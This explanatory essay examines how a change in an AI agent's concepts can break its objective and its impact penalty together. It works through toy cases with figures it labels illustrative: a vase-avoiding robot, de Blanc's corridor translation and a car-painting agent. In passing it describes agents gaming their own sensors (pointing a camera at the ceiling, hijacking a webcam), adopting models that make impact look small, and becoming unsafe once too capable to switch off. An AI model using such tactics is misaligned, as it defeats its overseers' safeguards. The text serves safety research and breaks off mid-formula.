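# When a change in an AI's concepts breaks both its objective and its impact penalty

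## Objectives, impact penalties and the world model both depend on

An impact penalty is a safety term in the score that an AI agent maximises. It lowers the score when the agent changes the world more than its task requires, to limit the harm from a badly specified goal. The goal and the penalty usually both take their inputs from the agent's world model, the internal account of what exists and how things change that the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. An agent that learns enough may come to describe the world in different concepts. The goal and the penalty could then fail together, in the unfamiliar situations where designers were counting on the penalty. Nearly all the evidence on whether this would happen is argument and small worked examples.

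### The combined score

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, DeepMind research scientist Victoria Krakovna described the standard toy example of a side effect. An agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands in its direct path. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the agent could have walked around it.

Suppose the agent is a household robot whose owner wants a cup from the far side of the room. The robot's world model contains the cup, a vase, some furniture and the owner, each with a position and a condition. The model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses, here objects, positions and conditions. A feature is any quantity the model can compute about a situation, such as the number of broken objects.

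The objective, written u, scores outcomes for the task. Suppose it gives 1 point for delivering the cup unbroken and subtracts 0.01 for each second the delivery takes. The direct route takes 5 seconds, smashes the vase and scores 0.95. The detour takes 8 seconds and scores 0.92. The objective is misspecified because it leaves out something the owner cares about, and a robot that maximises it will smash the vase to gain 0.03 points.

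Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that the agent maximise a combined score instead:

U = u − μR

R is the impact penalty, which grows with how much the agent changes the world, and μ is a weight. Let R count the objects whose position or condition the robot changes. The cup counts on either route, so R is 2 for the direct route and 1 for the detour. A robot that never leaves its dock has u = 0 and R = 0. The three scores are then 0.95 − 2μ, 0.92 − μ and 0, and the detour wins for any μ between 0.03 and 0.92. Below that range the vase breaks. Above it the robot stays in its dock. (These figures are illustrative and come from no published study.)

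Real ranges may be much narrower. The usual advice, which Krakovna repeated, is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent begins to do something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who lowers μ in fixed steps can jump from an idle agent to an unsafe one. They also relay the interpretation that the weight expresses how far the designer believes the objective may be wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein add that u should have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

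R also needs a baseline, the course of events against which it measures change. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Later proposals compare the agent's actions with doing nothing, either from the start of the task or from the previous moment, and both choices cause problems. Suppose a robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. If the baseline is doing nothing from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back after collecting its reward. Counting from the previous moment removes that reason, but it also removes the robot's reason to close a front door that it opened on the way to the shop. Doing nothing can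 also be a dangerous baseline, since a car on a motorway would crash if its driver did nothing.

The agent has to predict the baseline, whichever one designers choose, because nobody observes it. R therefore uses the world model twice, once to predict what will happen if the agent acts and once to predict what would have happened otherwise.

### Why charge for change at all

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why writing the harms into the objective instead would require a list that never ends. An AI told to "filter spam" could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to "cure this person's cancer" could do so by killing every cell in her body. A designer can add clauses against killing people, imprisoning them, and making them unhappy, but a more capable AI will need still more clauses.

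Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem by splitting a reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else. Designers think hard about the first part, but they can't foresee everything that could go wrong in the environment, which the second part has to cover. Because people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes is a crude substitute for the second part. Krakovna calls this "minimalistic value alignment".

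A general impact penalty still needs concepts. Every action physically rearranges particles everywhere, but as Armstrong and Levinstein remark, it hardly matters if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left. In practice, the choice of features determines that vases count and air molecules don't. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested taking those features from the agent itself. A household assistant would learn to represent objects in the course of its work, and designers could define the impact measure over those representations. This is a sensible way to save work, but it would also tie the penalty to the same learned concepts that the assistant uses to carry out its tasks.

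### Rewording, refining and replacing a model

An ontology shift is a change in the concepts of the world model. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (University of Tartu, 2016), starts from the premise that designers must express an agent's goals in the categories of its model, so changing the categories forces a change in the goals. Pärnpuu argues that several problems of very unequal difficulty are grouped under one name. For objectives and penalties, the most useful distinction is between rewording, refining and replacing a model.

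A reworded model makes the same predictions in other terms. Suppose the robot first records the positions of a table and the vase on it, and later records the table's position and the vase's position relative to the table. Each description converts into the other without loss, so the objective carries over exactly, and so does the penalty if someone converts it. But if the designers instead count changed variables again in the new description, pushing the table with the vase on it changes one variable rather than two, which halves the penalty even though the push has the same effect on the world.

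A refinement covers every situation the old model covered, and it draws finer distinctions or predicts better. Suppose the robot's first model has two conditions for crockery, intact and broken, and predicts that any hard knock breaks it. With experience, the robot learns that some knocks leave crockery cracked and others leave it in pieces. "Broken" could now include cracked things or exclude them. Things in pieces count as broken either way, and the old model doesn't settle whether cracked things do. Armstrong uses "splintering" for cases like this, where a refinement leaves several reasonable but conflicting ways to extend a concept.

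Replacement is more drastic, because the new model has no counterpart for the old concept. Armstrong gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). de Blanc (2011) raised the same difficulty for an agent whose goal refers to atoms but whose later physics may not. Pärnpuu's example is the goal of finding someone's sister when there is no sister. An impact penalty can also depend on a concept that the new model lacks. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes people who lose their religion and then see private blasphemy as trivial rather than very serious.

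The distinction between refinement and replacement is not sharp. A single change of theory can refine many concepts while abolishing one. Physicists abandoned the ether, for example, but could still predict most of what they had been able to predict before.

### Unfamiliar inputs with unchanged concepts

An agent can also fail in a new situation when its concepts haven't changed. Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented on Armstrong's original essay about splintering, gave the example of a classifier trained to sort small colour pictures into cats and dogs. Every cat in the training set is black and every dog is white, so the classifier learns to go by colour and later mislabels white cats and black dogs. Its possible inputs and its two labels are the same as before, and only the supply of pictures has changed. Holtman suggested treating this kind of change as something that happens to a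 system, and splintering as something a learning system does to itself.

Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since a remedy for one problem might work for the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. A designer can guard against strange inputs by controlling the environment or building a detector, but has to alter how the system learns to prevent a bad change of concepts. He agreed that once either failure has occurred, the options are much the same, including switching the agent off. He also conceded that the distinction depends partly on how one describes the system. In most neural networks, the formal set of features never changes and learning changes only the numerical parameters, so a theorist can describe almost any system as having a fixed ontology.

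Strange inputs can also make the objective and the penalty fail together. If the robot mistakes a glass sculpture for rubbish, only the penalty is affected, but if its camera misjudges all distances in bright sunlight, both terms are. An ontology shift is therefore one of several possible common causes. It has a wider effect than misreading a sculpture, which involves only one object, because a change in what "broken" means affects every use of the word in both u and R.

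### The worry, stated exactly

Designers define the objective u and the impact penalty R over features of one world model. When learning changes that model's concepts, either the designers or the agent's own learning process must extend both functions to the new concepts. An extension that gives a harmful outcome a high u may also give it a low R. The agent would then bring about the harm with little penalty.

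The cracked crockery example shows how this could happen. Suppose μ is 0.1, so the detour scores 0.82, and a third route squeezes past the vase in 6 seconds but knocks both the cup and the vase hard. Under the old model, the robot predicts that both objects will break, and the route scores −0.26. Under the refined model, it predicts that both will crack.

| How the refined model extends "broken" | u | R | U for squeezing past |
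|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks count in both terms | −0.06 | 2 | −0.26 |
| Cracks count in the objective only | −0.06 | 1 | −0.16 |
| Cracks count in the penalty only | 0.94 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Cracks count in neither term | 0.94 | 1 | 0.84 |

Only the last line beats the detour. Either term would have protected the crockery if it had kept the stricter meaning, and they fail together because both look up the same word. Raising the weight does not help, since the detour and the squeeze then carry equal charges and the squeeze is quicker. (These figures too are illustrative.)

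Many things have to go wrong to produce this result, and many broken penalties would do no harm. If the penalty starts to count every displaced air molecule as an impact, the robot stays in its dock, where it is useless but safe. If the penalty vanishes, it does little damage as long as the objective is sound.

Still, there are reasons to expect shifts in capable systems. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system may benefit from changing its features to predict better, and that designers would then have no control over how fine those features are. Pärnpuu stresses that designers cannot foresee the particular change while they are building the agent. Naiff and Goel want the concept of low impact to keep matching human intuition as the world model improves, and they found the literature on this question lacking. They also raise the worse possibility that the agent has an incentive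 to adopt a model that makes its impact look small.

In 2018, Alex Turner listed requirements for impact measures, before he and colleagues developed a penalty based on attainable utility (how well an agent could achieve various goals if it tried). One requirement was that a measure should not rely on value learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people want. Penalties are useful to the extent that value learning may fail, so Turner wanted to avoid "shared points of failure". Another was that the measure be "ontology-invariant", meaning that an agent that describes the world differently but does the same things, with the same effects, should calculate roughly the same impact. Turner justified this requirement on grounds of consistency and did not connect it with the first. Together, the two requirements imply that a shared ontology is itself a shared point of failure, even for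 a penalty that uses no value learning. In July 2020, Turner withdrew his endorsement of the list as a way of grading measures.

It may be impossible to satisfy both entries. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that ignores human values altogether probably cannot be useful. She gave an example, which she credited to Armstrong, of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that matters depends on whether the water was special to someone. A penalty that distinguishes the two cases needs some information about what people care about, and people express that in concepts that a shift can disturb.

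### What a common cause does to the odds

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables two safeguards. Some invented numbers show how much it can matter. Suppose that outside an ontology shift the objective fails with probability 0.1 and the penalty fails with probability 0.1, independently of each other. Suppose also that a shift occurs with probability 0.05 and always breaks both. The probability that both fail is

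0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595

Each term fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Someone who knew only this overall rate and assumed the failures were independent would estimate the probability of both terms failing as 0.145 × 0.145, or about 0.021. The true risk is nearly three times that estimate.

The penalty is meant to limit harm when the objective has failed. In those cases, the penalty also fails with probability 0.0595 / 0.145, or about 41 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent overall. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this, because without a shift the two terms fail independently and each works nine times in ten. Krakovna named a false sense of security as one way research on impact penalties could do harm, because designers who trust a penalty may leave out another safeguard that would have worked.

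Improving the two terms separately does not help much either. If each became ten times as reliable outside a shift, the joint failure rate would fall only from 0.0595 to 0.0501, because the shift alone contributes 0.05. Making the two terms less likely to fail together in a shift helps more. If a shift still always broke the objective but broke the penalty only half the time, the joint rate would be 0.0345. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a shift always breaks both terms, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

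Dung and Mai (2025) make this argument about safety techniques in general in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections in the hope that they will not all fail at once. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together in one case in ten, which is no better than having a single layer.

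Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that the cheap techniques, including training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, share almost all their weaknesses. They attribute the overlap to a common training process and a shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. More expensive proposals, such as a system built only to explain and predict, avoid most of those weaknesses. The comparison does not include impact penalties as a technique or a change of ontology as a condition. The closest condition it includes is dangerous generalisation from training to new situations, and Dung and Mai judge all but one of the techniques to be prone to it. They reached these conclusions by reasoning, without new experiments, and call the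 analysis exploratory.

Their advice does apply to penalties. They say research should often favour a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques over a more reliable one that tends to fail when the others do. With the invented numbers above, a penalty that failed independently of the objective could fail 41 per cent of the time and still leave the robot's owner no worse off than the shared-ontology penalty that fails 14.5 per cent of the time.

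## The corridor that proves longer: one translation for goal and penalty

A change of concepts can damage an agent's goal, its impact penalty or both, depending partly on how the agent carries them over to its new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a rule for carrying a goal over and tried it on a corridor small enough for a reader to check every number. Pärnpuu credits the paper with the first definition of the problem. The paper doesn't include an impact penalty, but adding one to the corridor example takes little extra arithmetic.

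### Two models of one corridor

The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three readings, "left end", "right end" and "neither", so the two middle cells look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while every other cell scores 0.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its goal assigns scores to only four, so it must work out how to score all five. De Blanc thinks the agent should plausibly still go to the right end. A less plausible answer is to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

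Both descriptions of the corridor are finite-state models, each with a fixed list of states that the agent can't observe directly. For each action, a table T gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A single table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Together, these tables describe a model completely. The two models differ in the number of cells but share the same actions and readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed facts about the agent's body.

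### Fitting the translation

The translation map φ gives each new cell a probability distribution over the old cells. A new cell's score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities:

u′(new cell) = Σ φ(old cell | new cell) × u(old cell)

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match the labels up. If their structures are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He expected the second case to be the usual one, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and therefore each other.

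To measure closeness, he added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old cells to new ones (it need not be a true inverse), and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new cell into old cells with φ, make a move in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, we should get what the new model predicts for the same move. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings.

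De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

It is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. Each model's own tables count as true, and the translated tables count as approximations. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is

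D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹), summed over both moves, plus D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

(The sensor terms here follow the paper's prose. The printed formula has an extra matrix in each, and the matrices don't multiply.)

A hill-climbing program searched for the two maps. It started from random numbers and kept making small changes that reduced the total. Such a search can get stuck at a point that no small change improves, even though a better answer exists elsewhere, and de Blanc found several of these points. His best φ from ten runs was:

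| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated goal scores 1 at new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent walks to the right end.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is fair for the old cells, where the middle two return to themselves with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.856, but it overstates the recovery of new cell 3. That cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and more often comes back as new cell 2 (0.360) or new cell 4 (0.355). The old model also simulates movement near new cell 3 badly. A step right from new cell 2 should end in new cell 3, but the simulated step ends there with probability only 0.283 and in new cell 4 with probability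 0.715.

### One map for both terms

Now add a penalty. (The calculations from here on, including those about robots and varnish, come from no published source.) Suppose the corridor's designers know that the varnish on one cell is wet, and they set R to 1 for standing on that cell and 0 for standing anywhere else. When the agent adopts the five-cell model, R needs translating as well, and the agent has only φ to do it with:

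R′(new cell) = Σ φ(old cell | new cell) × R(old cell)

If φ gives two new cells the same distribution over old cells, they get the same u′ and the same R′, so no weight μ can separate them. If one of the worse runs had assigned new cell 3 wholly to old cell 2, new cells 2 and 3 would have scored the same on every goal and penalty expressible in the four-cell model.

The φ in the table is less coarse than that, because no two new cells have the same distribution, but it still limits both terms. It maps new cell 2 entirely to old cell 2, and new cell 4 entirely to old cell 3. The score of new cell 3 is therefore always 0.503 times the score of new cell 2 plus 0.496 times the score of new cell 4, which is almost exactly their average. This holds for u, R and the combined score. If the newly discovered cell had an open hatch in its floor, no objective or penalty written over the old cells could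 make it score meaningfully worse than both its neighbours. A second penalty of the same kind would not help, since φ would average that one too.

The search minimises a quantity that includes neither u nor R, so a distinction that matters greatly to people but does not affect movement or sensor readings has no influence on φ. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online encyclopedia entry that Pärnpuu attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that redefining a goal's terms can decide a question of value. Its example is whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once "person" has to refer to parts of minds instead of whole human beings. Fitting a map only to predictions would settle such questions without regard to what anyone values.

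### Four arrangements

How much harm the averaging does depends on which cells the designers care about.

| Goal on | Penalty on | u′ for new cells 1 to 5 | R′ for new cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 4 | Old cell 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Old cell 4 | Old cell 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Old cell 3 | Old cell 1 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Old cell 3 | Old cell 2 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |

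With the goal at one end and the penalty at the other, both survive intact.

When the goal is at the right end and the penalty is on old cell 2, only the penalty blurs, and the robot becomes more cautious. Suppose it starts at the left end and incurs each cell's penalty on entering it. Reaching the goal is then worth 1 − μ in the old model and 1 − 1.503μ in the new one. For any μ between about 0.67 and 1, the robot would cross the four-cell corridor but not the five-cell one.

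When the goal is on old cell 3 and the penalty is at the left end, the translation blurs only the goal. The robot still prefers new cell 4, although it now gets about half the credit for stopping one cell to the left. This partial credit makes the robot perform somewhat worse for the designers if it has a reason to stop early, but doesn't lead it onto the penalised cell.

The robot can do damage when both terms blur. Suppose μ is 0.6 and the wet varnish covers new cells 2 and 3, the whole stretch that the designers had called cell 2. The robot is in new cell 4 when someone who needs the space tells it to move one cell either way. New cell 5 scores 0 and new cell 3 scores 0.496 − 0.6 × 0.503, or about 0.19, so the robot steps onto the varnish. In the old model, the varnish would have scored −0.6 and the right end 0, so the robot would have moved right.

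Either term would have kept the robot off the varnish if the translation had left that term intact. With the full charge in new cell 3, stepping there would score −0.10. With the blurred charge but no credit for being near the goal, it would score −0.30. The same is true for any μ between about 0.5 and 0.98, so the two errors can combine without an unlucky choice of weight. The request would have to be unusual, though, because a robot that can stay in new cell 4 has no reason to leave it.

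Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 table in which Armstrong ranked the dangers of such crises. Armstrong rated a little noise in the agent's goal as less dangerous than a lot of noise, partly because some precautions might remain useful. In the corridor, the penalty does remain useful when φ doesn't change it, but in the last arrangement the same map adds noise to both the goal and the penalty.

### When the penalty compares two states

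A penalty for standing on a cell is simpler than most impact penalties, which compare what happens against a baseline. De Blanc's rule translates a function of one state. To apply it to a function of two states, the designers have to make a choice that they don't face when they translate the objective.

Suppose the old penalty was 1 if the robot ended in a different cell from the baseline and 0 if it ended in the same one. The designers could translate the robot's new cell and the baseline's new cell into distributions over old cells, and set the penalty to the share of probability that doesn't overlap. If the baseline is new cell 1, the penalty for moving to new cell 2 is then 1. If the baseline is new cell 2, the penalty for moving to new cell 3 is about 0.5, although the robot has travelled just as far.

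Another option is to draw one old cell at random for the robot and another, independently, for the baseline, and penalize the robot whenever the two differ. Suppose the baseline is new cell 3 and the robot stays there. The draws differ about half the time, so the robot's average penalty is about 0.5 even though it has had no impact. The penalty for moving to either neighbour is also about 0.5, so it no longer gives the robot any reason to stay put. This failure affects only the penalty, and an objective that scores only the final cell could be unaffected.

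### Why the ends survive

The ends of the corridor have clear translations because the agent's sensor identifies them. In new cell 5, the sensor always reads "right end". If φ gave old cell 4 half the weight for new cell 5, the translated prediction would give that reading a probability of one half, which would add log 2, or about 0.69, to the total mismatch. Giving old cell 4 no weight would make the mismatch infinite.

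The reading in the three middle cells is "neither", whatever mixture of old cells 2 and 3 they translate into, so the sensor terms can't help place new cell 3 and the search has to rely on movement. No placement matches the movement exactly, because walking from one end to the other takes four moves in the new model and three in the old one.

Designers could use this. Suppose they had painted the varnished stretch red, given the robot a sensor that detects red, and included the colour in both models. Assigning half of new cell 3 to old cell 3, which isn't red, would then mispredict the sensor's reading half the time. A good fit would assign all of new cell 3 to old cell 2, and the penalty would apply there in full. The robot asked to leave new cell 4 would move right.

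A more extreme option is to define the goal entirely over the agent's perceptions, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the rest of the ontology changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal. Arbital gives the example of an agent told to obtain pictures of diamonds, which could take control of its own webcam and show it such pictures. A robot penalised for seeing spoiled varnish could likewise point its camera at the ceiling. Tying R to the sensors protects it from a change of concepts but makes it easier to cheat, and if u depends on the same camera, the robot may be able to cheat both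 terms at once.

### An agent that never changes its ontology

The corridor agent replaces one model with another, and an objector could doubt that this would happen. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. If its designers wrote both the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, every hypothesis it can consider is already in those terms, so it can never abandon them. When new evidence fits badly, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models the new findings in the old terms. Its objective and penalty then need no translation, although they may no longer refer to what the designers had in mind.

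Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, an imaginary agent that has enormous computing power and considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to make diamond, which it identifies as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Experiments that reveal quantum physics can't convince it that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows for parts. The simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, itself built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would actually do.

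A penalty written over atoms would have the same problem. It would count disturbed atoms in the imagined outer universe, and damage to the agent's real surroundings would matter only if the agent thought the damage also disturbed those outer atoms. If the agent thought its actions didn't affect the outer atoms, the penalty would be the same for every action.

Suppose the robot can consider only four-cell corridors but allows that its wheels may slip in the middle cells. It walks from end to end many times and always needs four moves where it expected three. If it had ruled out slipping, these observations would have had probability zero and it would have no hypothesis left. The slip rate that best explains them is one in three. After two moves from the left end, the robot is in new cell 3, but it believes it is in old cell 2 with probability 1/3 and in old cell 3 with probability 2/3. When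 it reaches new cell 3 from the right end, the probabilities are swapped.

The robot calculates both u and R from this belief, which takes the place of φ. A penalty on old cell 2 is now 0.33 in new cell 3 if the robot came from the left and 0.67 if it came from the right, though the floor is the same either way. Keeping the old ontology avoids an explicit translation, but both terms still depend on the same mistake.

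The fixed ontology can still produce better behaviour. In the last arrangement, with μ at 0.6, suppose the robot has just reached new cell 4 from the right end when the request to move arrives. A step left has an average score of −0.07, because the robot expects it to lead to old cell 2 with probability 2/3. A step right has an average score of 0.33, because the robot thinks its wheels may slip and leave it on the goal. The robot therefore moves right, which keeps the varnish safe.

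Arbital also gives a reason to expect practical agents not to stay with one ontology. An agent with limited computing power would probably keep descriptions at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would likely find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. If it rewrites its model to save computation, its goals and penalties need translating even though its beliefs about the fundamental laws haven't changed.

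### The limits of the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models and is computationally intractable for large ones. The corridor needs 20 numbers for φ and another 20 for φ⁻¹, while two models with a million states each would need a trillion for each map. Even with 20 numbers per map, the search found several local optima. The method also produces a best fit whether or not the old concept has a real counterpart in the new model, so finding a map doesn't guarantee that the concept has carried over.

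Readers raised other doubts in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was at least highly premature. Another asked why the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution counts as true. The full sum treats the two models alike, because each has to simulate the other, but the choice of measure still matters. This divergence becomes infinite when a model rules out a reading that occurs, and a milder measure might sacrifice some accuracy at the ends to fit the movement better.

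For practical use, de Blanc imagined programmers specifying a family of possible ontologies and translating the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. Designers who did this with a penalty could inspect its value in new cell 3 and correct it by hand, but only if they had thought of the five-cell corridor beforehand. Abram Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, still described ontological crisis as a problem on which researchers needed to make progress.

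De Blanc left several extensions to others, including continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. Replacing sensors is a particular problem for a penalty that relies on them. If the robot's new camera produced none of the old readings, the sensor terms could no longer help determine how φ maps the ends of the corridor, and the mapping would have to be based on movement alone.

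## From atoms to quarks: a penalty that is the same for every action

In the corridor, translation spread a penalty across neighbouring cells. A finer model of the world can do more damage by giving every action the same penalty. The penalty then has no effect on which action the agent chooses, whatever weight the designers put on it.

Arbital's *Low impact*, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a copy on LessWrong, describes how this could happen. Its running example is an agent told to paint all cars pink. The designers have ordinary paint in mind, but a very capable agent might use microscopic machines that copy themselves, coat every car and go on copying. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) sets the same task and asks for an agent that can do it without turning everything within its reach into pink cars.

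### Every act touches everything

The most obvious measure of impact is the number of variables that an action causally affects. During training, the agent may have a small causal model, with a few variables and arrows showing which ones influence which. In such a model, painting a car affects the car's colour, the paint supply and perhaps the garage floor. Messy plans get a higher penalty than tidy ones, and the designers see the agent choose tidy plans.

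In reality the effects extend beyond the garage. As Arbital points out, twitching a thumb moves atoms, whose gravity will eventually exert an infinitesimal force on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. An agent that learns this will draw an arrow from every action to everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach. Every action then affects the same variables and gets the maximum penalty.

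Arbital calls this a possible "treacherous context change", in which an agent that was safe in training becomes unsafe as its abilities or circumstances change. The change might come after the agent has become too intelligent for anyone to switch off.

The argument depends on counting effects without regard to their size, and a measure that ignored tiny effects would not notice the thumb's gravity. But small effects can grow. Weather is chaotic, so almost anything the agent does will eventually move most of the air in the atmosphere. If the penalty is at its maximum anyway, the agent has no reason not to steer a hurricane. One suggested patch is to count only the effects that the agent can foresee. Arbital worries that this would permit releasing poison as long as the agent didn't know whom it would hurt. (Armstrong and Levinstein's answer to chaos is to compare a very large number of coarse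 variables.)

Lindner and colleagues add that better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can trace more of its effects. They don't recommend restricting its predictions, since it needs them to avoid side effects at all. They also say the problem arises only in environments where ordinary actions, such as moving, have large effects. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have large effects, a penalty can prevent them and leave the agent free to work.

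### Nothing, or whatever the objective likes best

Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on the objective and has no penalty, while every other action has the same penalty c. The combined score of an action is then

U = u − μc

Subtracting the same amount from every action's score doesn't change how the actions rank. Whatever the weight μ, the agent takes the action it would have taken with no penalty if the highest available u is greater than μc, and does nothing if it is smaller.

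Now suppose the painting agent's world model has 1,000 variables and R is the share of them that a plan disturbs. Ordinary paint misses a few cars, so its u is 0.8, and it disturbs 3 variables. Self-replicating paint reaches every car, so its u is 1.0, and it disturbs 800. After the shift, the agent believes that both plans disturb all 1,000. (The numbers here and in the later examples, apart from reported experiments, come from no published source.)

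| Plan | U before, μ = 0.5 | U before, μ = 2 | U after, μ = 0.5 | U after, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary paint | 0.7985 | 0.794 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Self-replicating paint | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Before the shift, the agent picks ordinary paint at both weights, as it would at any weight between about 0.25 and 267. After the shift, it never picks ordinary paint. It picks self-replicating paint at any weight below 1 and does nothing at any weight above 1.

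The usual way of setting the weight offers some protection here. If the designers start at 1,000 and halve the weight until the agent acts, they stop at 250, and the shift then makes the agent idle. But if they resume halving to get it working again, the agent next acts at a weight of about 0.98, and it uses the self-replicating paint. Smaller steps would not help, because after the shift there is no weight at which the agent acts safely.

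Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in a case where the AI's concepts don't change. Their AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty that depends on the mass of the waste but not on its toxicity. If the penalty is weighted heavily, the plant shuts down, and if it is weighted lightly, the plant may release poison.

Two details of the penalty determine which way it fails. One is whether R is a share or a raw count. With a raw count, the weights that produced ordinary paint before the shift would have ranged from about 0.00025 to 0.27. If the new model has a million variables and every act disturbs them all, any weight above 0.000001 makes the agent idle, so every weight that used to work would fail safely. A share doesn't grow with the size of the model, which makes it easier to tune but removes this protection.

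The other question is whether doing nothing avoids the penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the AI is off. But an idle AI still runs on a computer, and Arbital notes that even a switching transistor moves electrons. Under the new physics, doing nothing could therefore have the same penalty as everything else. At a weight of 2, it would then score −2 and the self-replicating paint would score −1, and the paint would win at every other weight too. Arbital says that the agent would behave "as if it had no impact penalty". That is true at every weight if doing nothing has the same penalty as acting, but only at low weights if doing nothing avoids the penalty.

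### An agent that stops believing in atoms

A penalty can also become zero. Suppose R adds up how far each atom is expected to move from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. R reflects the size of each effect, so a thumb's effect on distant stars adds almost nothing. But if the agent concludes that the world contains no atoms, only quarks, the sum has no terms and R is 0 for every plan. The painting agent then chooses self-replicating paint, however heavily R is weighted.

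An objective written over atoms can fail in a similar way. According to Arbital, if the objective gives every universe made of quarks the same score, the agent chooses actions only by what they would achieve if atoms were fundamental, even though it gives that possibility only a small probability.

A penalty could keep the same kind of residual influence. Suppose μ is 2 and the painting agent still gives a 1 per cent probability to atoms being fundamental. If only the penalty refers to atoms, its effect shrinks a hundredfold. Ordinary paint scores about 0.800 and self-replicating paint scores 0.984, so the agent chooses the replicators. If the objective refers to atoms too, both terms shrink by the same factor. Ordinary paint then scores 0.0079, doing nothing scores 0 and self-replicating paint scores −0.006, so the agent chooses ordinary paint, as it did before the shift.

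Losing both terms therefore does less harm here than losing the penalty alone, because it preserves the balance between them. But this result depends on painting cars having similar effects in the atomic universe that the agent still considers possible. As with AIXI-atomic, that universe may be one in which a computer simulates the quarks, and painting cars might have quite different effects there.

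### A distance in every model

To stop R from going to zero, Arbital imagines a general distance between outcomes that is available in any model the agent might adopt. The penalty for a policy π would be

R(π) = E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ]

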